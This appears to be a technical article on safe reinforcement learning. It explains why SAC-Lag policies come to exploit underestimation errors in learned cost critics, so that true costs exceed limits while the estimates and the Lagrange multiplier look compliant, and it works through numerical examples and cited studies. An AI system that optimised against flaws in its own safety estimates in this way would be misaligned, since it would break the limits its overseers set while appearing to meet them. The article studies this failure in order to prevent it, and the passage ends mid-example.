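# How Policies Exploit Errors in Learned Cost Critics in Safe Reinforcement Learning

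## Cost limits, cost critics and learning from stored data

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. The harm is measured by a second number, the cost, which the agent receives with the reward after every action. For example, a robot might gain reward for approaching a target and incur a cost of 1 for every moment it spends in a forbidden area. The agent cannot observe future costs, so many methods train a neural network, the cost critic, to predict them. Training then uses these predictions to adjust the policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. If the predictions are too low, the policy can settle on behaviour that exceeds the limit even though its predicted cost is within it.

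In PointGoal1, a task from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, a simple simulated robot drives towards a target across a floor with eight hazard regions. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, plotted the path of a robot fully trained with SAC-Lag, the standard off-policy method for such problems. The robot takes a greedy path close to the edges of the hazards and occasionally drives into one. The plot doesn't show what the cost critic predicted, but Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared predicted and actual costs on two other tasks. They ran the current SAC-Lag policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost it incurred. The critic's estimate was far below this average, and the policy did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

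### The constrained decision problem

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t the agent observes a state s and draws an action a from its policy π. The environment returns a reward r, a cost c that is never negative, and a next state s′ that depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ, nearly always 0.99 in this literature, shrinks a reward or cost that lies k steps ahead by a factor of γ^k. The agent's problem is then:

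maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. Papers differ on whether to discount the costs in the constraint as well. Benchmarks report the undiscounted total over an episode, while the critic estimates discounted sums, and the two need to be reconciled later.

The limit applies only to the average cost. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) evaluated SAC-Lag on PointGoal1 over 500 episodes with a limit of 25 and found a mean cost of 21.3, with a standard deviation of 24.4. The policy meets the limit, but a spread that wide means some episodes went well over 25. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) object to constraining the average because it can hide rare but catastrophic failures. Most work on critic error still constrains the average.

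A constraint is awkward to train against directly. The usual way round is Lagrangian relaxation, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as often the most practical route to a constrained policy. It folds the constraint into the objective with an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0, the multiplier:

max over π, min over λ of E[reward] − λ (E[cost] − d)

The multiplier sets how heavily cost is penalised in the policy's objective. It rises while cost is above the limit, which pushes the policy to reduce cost, and falls while cost is below the limit, which shifts the policy towards reward. Algorithms that alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier in this way are called primal-dual.

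### Two critics and their targets

To improve its policy, the agent needs to know how much reward and cost an action will lead to in the long run. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) does the same for cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines the two critics identically, except that c replaces r.

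One could train a cost critic by running each episode to its end and adding up what happened. That is slow, and it ties the critic to whichever policy ran the episode. Off-policy methods use a bootstrapped target, which needs only a single step of experience:

y_c = c + γ Q_c(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π at s′

Training adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the squared gap between Q_c(s, a) and y_c. Suppose the robot is a few steps short of a hazard. Its latest step has cost c = 0, but the critic's estimate at the next state is 3, so the target is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. The update moves the estimate for the earlier state towards 2.97, even though the step itself incurred no cost. Repeated updates spread the hazard's predicted cost to earlier states, one step per update.

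Errors spread in the same way. Apart from c, the target depends on the critic's own estimate, so if the estimate at s′ should have been 5, the target for s is too low by almost 2 and the critic learns the wrong value. Implementations slow this feedback by computing targets from a lagging copy of the network, called the target network, which moves a small fraction of the way (commonly 0.5%) towards the live network at each update. This stabilises learning but does not remove existing bias.

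A cost critic's estimates can drift far outside the range of possible values. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, the true value must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Simsir and colleagues report in their implementation notes that the critic fell to about −800 in one of their SAC-Lag runs, and the run's return collapsed. They attribute this to the policy, which keeps pushing the estimated cost down, and to the plain algorithm, which has nothing to stop it at zero. They now put a lower bound on the critic's estimates. This rules out negative values but does not correct an estimate of 1 when the true value is 5.

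### Fresh data and stored data

An on-policy method updates the policy only with experience that the current policy has just gathered, then discards the data. An off-policy method stores each transition (s, a, r, c, s′) in a replay buffer, which typically holds up to a million transitions, and draws a random batch of perhaps 256 for every update. Much of the batch comes from earlier versions of the policy.

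Learning from stored data can reduce the number of new samples an agent needs. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, point out that sample efficiency directly determines how expensive training is when an agent has to collect its data in the real world, as in mixed traffic or healthcare advice. Liu and colleagues gave every method three million steps on PointGoal1. The off-policy method SAC-Lag reached an average reward of 20.6, while constrained policy optimization (CPO), an on-policy method, reached 7.1 at a similar safety cost. CPO was still improving on several tasks when training ended, so the comparison shows how quickly the methods learn but doesn't establish how well each would eventually perform.

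Most safe reinforcement learning is on-policy because, as Li and colleagues explain, each update can enforce the cost limit directly when the policy being trained also gathers the data. Off-policy methods lack this direct enforcement and have a poor record of keeping to limits both during and after training.

The bootstrapped target uses a state s′ from the buffer and an action a′ from the current policy, which may now select actions that no earlier version tried in that state. The buffer holds no record of what those actions cost, so the critic extrapolates. Wu and colleagues identify this mismatch between stored and current behaviour as the reason cost estimates are worse off-policy.

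### One training step of SAC-Lag

SAC-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular off-policy algorithm whose policies are deliberately random. SAC gives the agent a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out its choice of action is, and a coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. An early version of SAC-Lag limited the cost at each time step, but *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) notes that the same method extends easily to a limit on the total cost.

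The agent first acts in the environment and stores the result. It then draws a batch from the buffer and updates its critics. There are two reward critics, Q_r1 and Q_r2, which start from different random weights and share one target:

y_r = r + γ [min(Q_r1, Q_r2)(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

Taking the smaller of the two estimates guards against overestimation, because an action gets a high value only if both networks assign it one. The cost critic trains on the target y_c defined above, without a second network or an entropy term.

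Next comes the policy, or actor. For each state in the batch it proposes an action a, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to reduce this loss:

α log π(a | s) − min(Q_r1, Q_r2)(s, a) + λ Q_c(s, a)

The first term rewards randomness, the second high estimated reward and the third low estimated cost. The objective does not include the true cost. Suppose λ = 2, and ignore the entropy term. An action with reward 10 and true cost 3 scores 10 − 6 = 4, while one with reward 9 and true cost 1 scores 9 − 2 = 7, so the policy should prefer the second. But if the critic estimates the first action's cost as 1, that action scores 8 and the policy moves towards it. The actor cannot distinguish actions whose true cost is low from those whose cost the critic underestimates, and a search for low estimates finds many underestimates.

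The last update is to the multiplier, with a small step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (E[Q_c] − d))

Liu and colleagues use this form, averaging over the batch, so a critic that underestimates cost also lowers the multiplier. Other implementations, including the SAC-Lag baseline of Simsir and colleagues, replace the critic's estimate here with the measured cost of recent episodes, so the critic's error does not directly enter the multiplier update. Measured cost must be recent to be useful. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that frequent multiplier updates from a large stock of old samples made the multiplier overshoot and kept it from settling. Finally, the algorithm moves the target networks a small step towards the live ones, and the cycle repeats.

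The algorithm trains two critics for reward and cautiously uses the smaller estimate, but it trains only one for cost, the quantity with the hard limit, and uses that estimate unadjusted. A cautious rule for cost would use the larger of two estimates. Some variants do add a second cost critic. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains two expressly to prevent underestimated risk. But a single cost critic is the usual arrangement, and most SAC-Lag baselines use it.

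### From an episode limit to the critic's scale

A typical benchmark sets the limit at 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The critic's output is a discounted sum, in which costs a few hundred steps away hardly register, so 25 is the wrong number to compare it with. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion that rests on the assumption that costs fall evenly across the episode. For an episode of H steps:

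limit on the critic's scale = (d / H) × (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)

With d = 25 and H = 1,000, the agent may incur an average cost of 0.025 per step. At a discount of 0.99, the second factor is almost exactly 100, so the limit becomes 2.5.

An error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 100 would count as excellent accuracy in most uses of a neural network, but here it is 40% of the discounted budget of 2.5. If the critic's estimate is too low by 1, a policy with a true discounted cost of 3.5 appears to meet the limit exactly, although it would accumulate a cost of 35 per episode at an even rate. The same error is proportionally larger under the tighter limit of 5 per episode that Liu and colleagues also test, which converts to a discounted budget of 0.5, half the size of the error.

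The figure also depends on the length of the episode. Simsir and colleagues apply the formula to one of their baselines and get 2.50 on most tasks but 9.19 on two others, where the robot repeats each action four times and so makes only 250 decisions per episode. On those two tasks, an error of 1 is about 11% of the budget.

Costs are rarely spread evenly over an episode, especially in navigation, where a robot that clips a hazard incurs cost for several steps in a row and then none for a long while. Suppose a policy is exactly at its limit and all 25 units come in one unbroken stretch. The true discounted cost is about 22 when the robot enters the hazard, but only about 1.1 300 steps earlier. The average over all the states of the episode is still roughly 2.5, unless the stretch falls very early, so the conversion is reasonable for a batch average but unreliable for any single state. *Beyond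 Hard Constraints* (2026) deals with part of this by recomputing the threshold at every step from the budget and the time remaining. If a robot had spent 20 of its 25 units by the halfway point, its threshold would be about 1.0. If it then incurred no further cost, the threshold would rise to about 1.8 with 250 steps left.

### The benchmark tasks

Nearly all the experiments on cost critics use two families of simulated tasks. In the navigation tasks of Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, a small robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards, and the cost is sparse (zero at most steps). In the speed-limited locomotion tasks, a body such as Hopper, HalfCheetah or Ant earns reward for running and usually incurs a cost of 1 at every step where it exceeds a set speed. Wu and colleagues use an older version in which the cost is the speed itself.

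Results for SAC-Lag on these tasks vary a good deal between papers. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 25, Keswani and colleagues report an average cost of 7.2, well below the limit. Liu and colleagues report 195.3, with a standard deviation of 389.3 across evaluation episodes from five training runs. Those two figures are almost exactly what we would see if one run in five broke the speed limit at nearly every step and the other four hardly ever did. The rewards are also consistent with this explanation. If it is right, none of the five policies had a cost near the average, and an experiment that happened to include only four good runs would have shown no problem.

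## Why minimising a noisy cost estimate makes costs look too low

A cost critic can be right on average and still predict too little cost for the actions a policy takes. Its estimates all contain some error, and a policy that minimises predicted cost tends to choose actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. A company that always hires the lowest of ten bidders has the same problem, because the lowest bid often comes from the bidder who most underestimated the job. Reinforcement learning researchers first worked this out for rewards, where the policy seeks high values and the estimates come out too high. Most of the theory is the same for cost critics, with the sign reversed.

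### The smallest of several noisy estimates

Let Q_c(s, a) be the true discounted cost of an action and Q̂_c(s, a) the critic's estimate of it. Suppose the error, Q̂_c − Q_c, averages zero for every action. Then:

E[min over a of Q̂_c(s, a)] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s, a)

The smallest estimate can't exceed the estimate for any particular action, so its average can't exceed any action's true cost, including the lowest. The average equals the lowest true cost only if the action with that cost always has the smallest estimate.

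Wu et al. and Gao et al. both use this inequality to explain why cost critics underestimate costs. It dates back to *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993), which showed that the largest of several noisy reward estimates is too high on average.

Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 2.5, which is the discounted budget for a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The lowest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the expected minimum estimate is 2.5 − 0.77 = 1.73. This is almost a third below the budget, even though the action's true cost equals the budget.

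Thrun and Schwartz assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, which gives a bias of ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) for n actions of equal value. With ten actions and a standard deviation of 0.5 (ε = 0.87), the bias is 0.71. Normal errors with the same standard deviation give 0.77, so the shape of the distribution matters little here. The number of actions matters more. With normal errors, the bias rises from 0.28 for two actions to 1.25 for a hundred. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the bias of Q-learning, an older algorithm that always bootstraps from the action with the highest estimate. That bias also grows with the noise and the number of actions.

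The bias also depends on how close the actions' true costs are to each other. If one action costs 2.5 and the other nine cost 5, errors of this size almost never change which action has the lowest estimated cost, so the bias is nearly zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to roughly equally good places, and near zero in games, where few moves are good. The robots in Safety-Gymnasium do fine-grained navigation.

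The independence assumption is less realistic. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar actions, so its errors on them are similar too. If every pair of errors in the example had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would halve to 0.38. If the error were the same for all ten actions, it would not affect the choice.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a bound that doesn't assume independent errors. Applied to costs, the bound concerns n actions that have the same true cost and whose estimation errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C. The lowest estimate is then too low by at least √(C/(n − 1)), which is 0.17 for ten actions and C = 0.25. Correlation between errors can therefore make the bias much smaller, but some bias always remains if the errors differ between actions and sum to zero.

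### Choosing by reward and cost together

The inequality describes an agent that only minimises cost. Wu and colleagues apply it whenever the multiplier λ is above zero, and Gao and colleagues apply it while the policy is violating its constraint. But a SAC-Lag policy favours actions with a high Q̂_r − λQ̂_c, so it can choose an action because the reward critic overestimates its value, even if the cost critic is exactly right.

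An idealised case shows how the bias divides between the two critics. (The calculation is an illustration, not a published result.) Take n actions with equal true reward and equal true cost, and give the critics independent normal errors with standard deviations σ_r and σ_c. The error in an action's score has variance σ_r² + λ²σ_c². At the winning action it averages m√(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²), where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The cost critic contributes to this error in proportion to its share of the variance. Dividing that contribution by −λ turns it back into an error in cost:

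expected cost error at the chosen action = −mλσ_c² / √(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²)

For ten actions m is 1.539. With both standard deviations at 0.5, the errors at the chosen action are:

| λ | Expected reward error | Expected cost error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.69 | −0.34 |
| 1 | +0.54 | −0.54 |
| 2 | +0.34 | −0.69 |
| 5 | +0.15 | −0.75 |

In this example, when the cost penalty λ is 0, the policy ignores the cost critic, so the critic's errors average out. As λ rises, the reward estimate becomes less biased and the cost estimate becomes more biased, with the cost bias approaching the 0.77 seen under pure minimisation.

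The cost error also depends on how noisy the critics are relative to each other. If σ_r were 5 instead of 0.5, the cost error at λ = 1 would be only −0.08, because the reward critic's errors would determine nearly every choice. The multiplier λ would have to reach 10 before the two critics' errors influenced the choice equally.

The cost critic can also overestimate the cost of the chosen action. The reward and cost critics learn from the same batches and have the same gaps in their data, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the expected cost error has the same sign as ρσ_r − λσ_c. For example, if the errors have equal standard deviations and ρ is 0.5, the critic overestimates the cost on average whenever λ is below 0.5. Underestimation is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, for a Lagrangian method with a sizeable multiplier.

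### How bootstrapping adds up small errors

So far the bias belongs to one choice in one state, but bootstrapped targets pass it back to earlier states. Suppose the policy's preference for low estimates shifts the estimate by the same amount b at every next state, and let e be the critic's error once it has settled. The target's error is then γ(e + b). A settled critic matches its targets, so e = γ(e + b), which gives:

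e = γb / (1 − γ)

With b = −0.02 and a discount factor of 0.99, e is −1.98. A shift of 0.02 is only 4% of the standard deviation in the ten-action example, but bootstrapping turns it into an underestimate equal to about four fifths of a discounted budget of 2.5. The error approaches this size only over a long chain of states. It is −0.19 if the bias acts over ten steps and −1.26 over a hundred.

Thrun and Schwartz derived the same sum for rewards, then tested its consequences on a simulated robot that had to get past an obstacle to reach a goal. Even with the best function approximator, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above, a range that includes the usual 0.99. With one of the weaker approximators, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. The 0.98 threshold doesn't carry over to today's networks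 and training methods, but errors still accumulate according to the same sum.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which introduced the off-policy algorithm TD3, gives a more general account. No critic fits its targets exactly, so each update leaves a small residual. The paper shows that the critic's estimate equals the true expected total minus the discounted sum of all future residuals. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost critic that falls short by 0.02 at every step underestimates the total by 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. Residuals of mixed sign would largely cancel, but selecting for low cost estimates pushes them in the same direction.

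One of their experiments separates the two influences. They trained critics on the Hopper locomotion task with target networks that updated at different speeds. When the policy was fixed, the estimates settled to similar values at every speed, even without a target network. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast-updating target networks made the estimates diverge. In this experiment, a critic's own errors were manageable until a policy started to optimise against them.

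### Separating the choice from the estimate

Q-learning has this bias because it uses the same estimates to choose an action and to evaluate it. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning (2010) trains two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it. In the ten-action cost example, the second critic's errors are independent of the first's, so its expected estimate for the chosen action is 2.5, the true cost.

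When the actions differ in true value, the method errs slightly in the opposite direction. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) refers to the proof that the method underestimates the highest achievable reward, because the action it picks isn't always the best one. For costs, it would slightly overestimate the lowest achievable cost.

Van Hasselt and colleagues later tested DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari games. They compared its predicted values with the discounted rewards the trained agents then collected. The predictions were consistently too high, in some games vastly so, and in the two most extreme cases the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their alternative, Double DQN, picks actions with the main network and evaluates them with the lagging target network, and its predictions were much closer to the discounted rewards its agents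 collected.

But the lagging network shares many of the main network's errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two sets of estimates on different batches and used each to evaluate the other's choices. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

In actor-critic methods the lagging copy helps even less, because the policy changes so slowly that the critic and its copy produce almost the same estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues measured similar overestimation in an actor-critic version of Double DQN and in DDPG, the algorithm they built TD3 on. The lagging copy of SAC-Lag's cost critic has the same weakness.

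A second critic is not automatically independent either. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-VI* that disagreement between two critics cannot reveal an error that both share. Critics that learn from the same replay buffer are likely to share some errors.

SAC takes the smaller of two reward estimates, a correction that comes from TD3 and can overshoot. In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) ran SAC and TD3 on Safety Gym with costs subtracted from the reward, so that one value covered both. Both algorithms underestimated this value in all the tasks with the Point and Car robots, although selection alone would have made it too high. The direction of a critic's bias therefore depends partly on the algorithm's corrections, and SAC-Lag's single cost critic has none.

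### Policies that improve in small steps

A SAC-Lag policy is a neural network, and each update shifts its actions slightly in the direction that improves the estimated score, without comparing every action to find the one with the lowest estimated cost. Fujimoto and colleagues argued that these small steps are enough to produce overestimated rewards. Their argument covers deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Gao and colleagues adapted it to argue that costs are underestimated.

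Imagine two possible updates of the same small size, both starting from the current policy and both meant to reduce cost. One follows the slope of the critic's estimate and produces a policy π̂. The other follows the slope of the true cost, which the agent can't observe, and produces the correctly updated policy π*. Averaged over states, three comparisons then hold:

- Q̂_c(π̂) ≤ Q̂_c(π*), because a step along the critic's own slope lowers the critic's estimate the most.
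- Q_c(π*) ≤ Q_c(π̂), because a step along the true slope lowers the true cost the most.
- Q̂_c(π*) ≤ Q_c(π*), by assumption: the critic does not overestimate the cost of the correctly updated policy.

Together they form a chain:

Q̂_c(π̂) ≤ Q̂_c(π*) ≤ Q_c(π*) ≤ Q_c(π̂)

The two ends give the conclusion, which is that the critic underestimates the cost of the policy that training actually produces.

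For example, suppose a robot controls its steering and its speed. Changing the steering lowers the true cost by 1 per unit, and changing the speed has no effect. The critic has the right slope for steering but gives speed the same slope. A step of length 0.1 along the true slope changes only the steering, and both the estimated and the true cost fall by 0.10. A step of the same length along the critic's slope changes both controls equally. The estimate falls by 0.14 but the true cost by only 0.07, so an estimate that was accurate before the step is now 0.07 too low.

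This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the critic doesn't overestimate the cost of π*, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The steps are tiny, so π* and π̂ are both close to the current policy, and the critic's error is nearly the same at all three. Gao and colleagues justify the assumption by the unavoidable noise in function approximation, but unbiased noise would make the critic's estimate too high about as often as too low. If the critic in the example had started 0.5 too high, it would still be 0.43 too high after the step. The reward version of the argument has the same problem, since it assumes that the critic doesn't underestimate the correctly updated policy.

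In their supplement, Fujimoto and colleagues also treat steps whose length varies with the steepness of the slope, as in ordinary training. For these steps they need the stricter condition that the critic's average estimate equals the true value for every policy along the first part of the correct path. Few real critics will meet this condition, but it doesn't assume that the critic errs in a particular direction. A critic can therefore be accurate on average along the correct path and still become biased once the policy follows the critic's slope.

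The first two comparisons alone imply, with no assumption about the critic's error, that the error at π̂ is no higher than the error at π*. Following the critic therefore leaves its cost estimate at least as optimistic as following the true cost would. In the steering example, each step lowers the error by 0.07, so a critic that started 0.5 too high would be too low after eight steps if nothing corrected its slopes. Minimising the estimate pushes the error steadily down, but whether the estimate ends up below the true cost depends on where it started and how quickly the critic learns, so it has to be measured. Gao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both report underestimates in the algorithms they measured.

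SAC-Lag's updates follow the slope of the whole score, so the same reasoning shows only that the combined error in reward and cost becomes more optimistic, not how much of that error falls on cost. SAC's policies are also random, so an action with a spuriously low cost estimate is of little use if the actions around it have high estimated costs. Fujimoto and colleagues worried that deterministic policies would settle on narrow peaks in the critic's estimate, so TD3 adds noise to the actions in its targets. SAC's randomness has a similar effect, but it doesn't protect against a wide region of underestimated cost.

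### Actions the stored data does not cover

The bias grows with the size of the critic's errors, which tend to be largest where the critic has no data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error and trace it to three causes. The buffer may contain nothing similar to the action being evaluated, or too few samples to represent a random environment correctly. Training also weights each action by how often it appears in the buffer, which can differ greatly from how often the current policy takes it.

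"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" trained two DDPG agents on Hopper at the same time. One acted in the environment, and the other learned from the same transitions without acting. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active agent's stayed stable. In another test, an agent that learned from a million transitions of expert behaviour soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, because the critic had overestimated their value.

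Extrapolation errors don't inherently make cost estimates too high or too low, but a policy trained to minimise those estimates tends to choose actions whose costs are underestimated, so the estimates for its chosen actions are biased downward. Sparse costs may add to this bias. If nearly all the stored transitions in a region have zero cost, little in the data would lead a network to predict a higher cost for a nearby action that leads into a hazard. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested that a critic of rewards should predict low values where it has little data, and the equivalent for costs is to predict high values.

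Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured the gap directly in *MAD-TD*. They trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk and kept about 5% of the transitions out of training. At regular intervals they reset the simulator to the held-out states, let the current policy choose an action and simulated what followed. The critic's error was higher on the held-out transitions than on the training data, and higher still on the current policy's actions, which the targets of off-policy learning depend on. This happened even with two critics and a network design meant to prevent divergence.

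A larger network doesn't remove the problem. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to the exact values of ten actions at a limited set of states. A more flexible polynomial matched every sampled point but had larger errors between them, which inflated the maximum over the ten actions even more.

An agent that keeps collecting data can correct these errors. If the critic underestimates the cost of an action, the policy tends to take it, the environment returns the true cost, and the transition enters the buffer. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) describes the same correction for overestimated rewards. With costs, the agent must incur the harm to learn about it. Overestimated costs are not corrected this way, because the policy avoids those actions and gathers no data on them.

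The correction can also be slow. With a million transitions in the buffer and batches of 256, a given transition is sampled about once every 3,900 updates, or roughly once every four episodes of 1,000 steps at one update per step. Repeated visits to the hazard speed this up, but if the cost arrives several steps after the action that caused it, the correction still has to propagate back through the bootstrapped targets.

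More updates per step reuse the data faster, but they also give the policy more chances to exploit existing errors. Voelcker and colleagues compared 1, 8 and 16 updates per step and found that overestimation grew with the number of updates. New data kept the estimates from diverging completely, but severe early errors faded slowly. This matters for safe reinforcement learning because the method of Wu and colleagues relies on a high ratio of updates to data for its sample efficiency, as Li and colleagues note.

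An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot correct an underestimate of an action's cost by taking the action and observing the actual cost, so it can keep preferring that action for as long as it trains.

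## Why cost errors do different harm from reward errors

Reward estimates come out too high and cost estimates too low for the same reason, but the two errors do different damage. Wu and colleagues argue that a reward critic can be far from the true values and still improve the policy, as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset. It also makes the stronger claim that approximation errors don't hurt the reward critic at all as long as the actions keep their order.

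The argument is mostly right, but it doesn't distinguish between two uses of the cost critic. The policy update depends on how cost differs between actions, while the multiplier update may depend on how large the cost is. An error can affect one of these without affecting the other.

### When ranking is enough

If a reward critic's estimates are all 50 too high, the differences between the estimates for different actions stay the same, so the policy does not change. Nothing else in SAC-Lag depends on the overall level of the reward estimates.

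Ranking rewards correctly isn't quite enough, though, because the policy trades reward against cost. With the multiplier λ at 2, an action with reward 10 and cost 3 scores 4, and one with reward 7 and cost 1 scores 5, so the policy should prefer the second. A reward critic that doubles every value keeps the rewards in the right order but changes the scores to 14 and 12, so the policy prefers the first. The multiplier can undo this error. If the extra cost raises λ to 4, the scores become 8 and 10, and the policy prefers the second action again. Adjusting λ can't correct a critic that stretches some reward gaps more than others in this way.

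Wu and colleagues point out that the objective is extremely sensitive to the estimated cost near the limit. If a policy's estimated cost is slightly above the limit, the best multiplier λ is infinite, and if it is slightly below, the best λ is zero. Real implementations move λ in small steps, so the damage builds up gradually. Liu and colleagues list a step size of 0.00001 for their locomotion tasks. At that step size, an error of 0.8 in the cost signal changes λ by only 0.000008 per update, but by 8 over a million updates if it persists. λ accumulates the gap between the cost signal and the limit, so it settles only when that gap averages zero.

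### Slope and level

The actor never compares a cost estimate with the limit in plain SAC-Lag. It adjusts each action in the direction that improves the estimated score, which depends on the slopes of the two critics:

slope of the score = ∂Q̂_r/∂a − λ ∂Q̂_c/∂a

Adding a constant to Q̂_c changes neither slope. Even an offset that varies from state to state has no effect here, because the actor only compares actions within the same state. For a given λ, the actor therefore needs both critics to estimate the differences between actions correctly. The policy update in C-OPAC², the constrained algorithm of Markowitz and colleagues, subtracts a learned average for the state from every cost estimate, which leaves only these differences.

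The level of the cost estimate can matter in the multiplier update. When the update uses the critic, λ rises or falls according to E[Q̂_c] − d, so a constant error in the estimate shifts this difference by its full amount. Cost is especially vulnerable because of this comparison with d, and an algorithm can avoid the problem by updating the multiplier from a different signal.

Some algorithms also use the level elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, CAL, replaces λ in the actor's update with max(0, λ + κ(E[Q̂_c] − d)), where Q̂_c is a pessimistic estimate and κ is a constant, set to 10 on most tasks. With κ = 10, an average estimate that is 0.8 too low immediately reduces the weight on cost by 8, or to zero if the weight was below 8. The main method of Guo and colleagues has no multiplier. It maximises reward when the estimated cost is clearly below the budget, minimises cost when the estimate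 is clearly above it, and blends the two objectives in between. An error in level can therefore make the agent pursue the wrong objective.

### Where a critic-driven multiplier comes to rest

A cost limit of 25 over 1,000 steps is 2.5 on the critic's discounted scale. With bootstrapping, a shift of only −0.008 at every next state is enough to make all of the cost critic's estimates 0.8 too low.

A policy exactly at the limit has a true cost of 2.5 and an estimated cost of 1.7. The multiplier therefore falls, and the policy takes more risks for the sake of reward. When the true cost reaches 3.0, the estimate is 2.2, and the multiplier is still falling although the policy now breaks the limit. It comes to rest only when the estimate reaches 2.5:

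Q_c − 0.8 = 2.5, so Q_c = 3.3

If costs fall evenly over the episode, that is about 33 per episode against a limit of 25. Neither the critic's estimate nor the multiplier reveals the problem, because the estimated cost equals the limit and λ is steady. When the true cost is between 2.5 and 3.3, the multiplier falls when it should rise, which is the failure Wu and colleagues warn about. Above 3.3 it rises, but more slowly than it should.

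The excess depends only on the error, so it is larger relative to a tight limit. With a limit of 5 per episode, or 0.5 on the critic's scale, the same error makes the multiplier settle at a true cost of 1.3. That is 13 per episode, more than two and a half times the limit. If the error is instead proportional, and the critic predicts half the true cost everywhere, the multiplier settles at a true cost of twice the limit, whatever the limit is.

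An overestimate of 0.8 is safer but wasteful. Under the limit of 25, the policy settles at a true cost of 1.7, or about 17 per episode, and gives up whatever reward it could have gained by using the remaining 8 units. Under the limit of 5, even a policy that never incurs any cost has an estimated cost of 0.8, which exceeds 0.5, so λ rises without end and the cost term outweighs the reward. Underestimation can leave the constraint with no effect. If the policy that ignores cost altogether has a true cost of 3.0, its estimated cost is below the limit, and λ can fall to zero and stay there.

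These figures assume that the replay batch resembles the states the current policy visits. If it doesn't, the signal can be wrong even with a perfect critic. A buffer full of states near hazards, which the policy has since learned to avoid, makes the average cost too high. States from a cautious early phase make it too low.

### What measured cost can correct

The multiplier can use the cost of recent episodes instead. If C is their average total cost, the update becomes:

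λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − 25))

The uniform error of −0.8 now does no harm, because the slopes in the actor's update are correct and λ moves until the actual cost per episode averages 25. A critic that halves every cost is also harmless, because λ settles at twice its proper value and the product λQ̂_c is unchanged. The comparison with the limit also needs no conversion to the discounted scale. Keswani and colleagues chose a measured signal for their algorithm, SL-SAC, so that errors in the critic's values would not affect the penalty. Markowitz and colleagues use only the costs from the latest training epoch, so that the multiplier reflects the states the agent currently visits.

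Measured cost is noisy. With the spread between episodes that Liu and colleagues found for SAC-Lag on PointGoal1, the average cost over ten independent episodes has a standard error of about 7.7, nearly as large as the excess of 8 that the biased critic produced. But the noise pushes λ up about as often as down, so much of it cancels over many updates, while a biased critic pushes in the same direction every time.

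Errors that differ between actions are harder to deal with. Suppose a robot has three options, with rewards and costs as discounted totals and a cost budget of 2.5:

| Action | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut past the hazard | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Go round it | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With correct estimates, the best policy cuts past the hazard 37.5% of the time and otherwise goes round it. This policy uses its full cost budget of 2.5 and earns a reward of 8.75. The estimates in the table give both routes the same cost, so cutting past the hazard scores higher at every value of λ.

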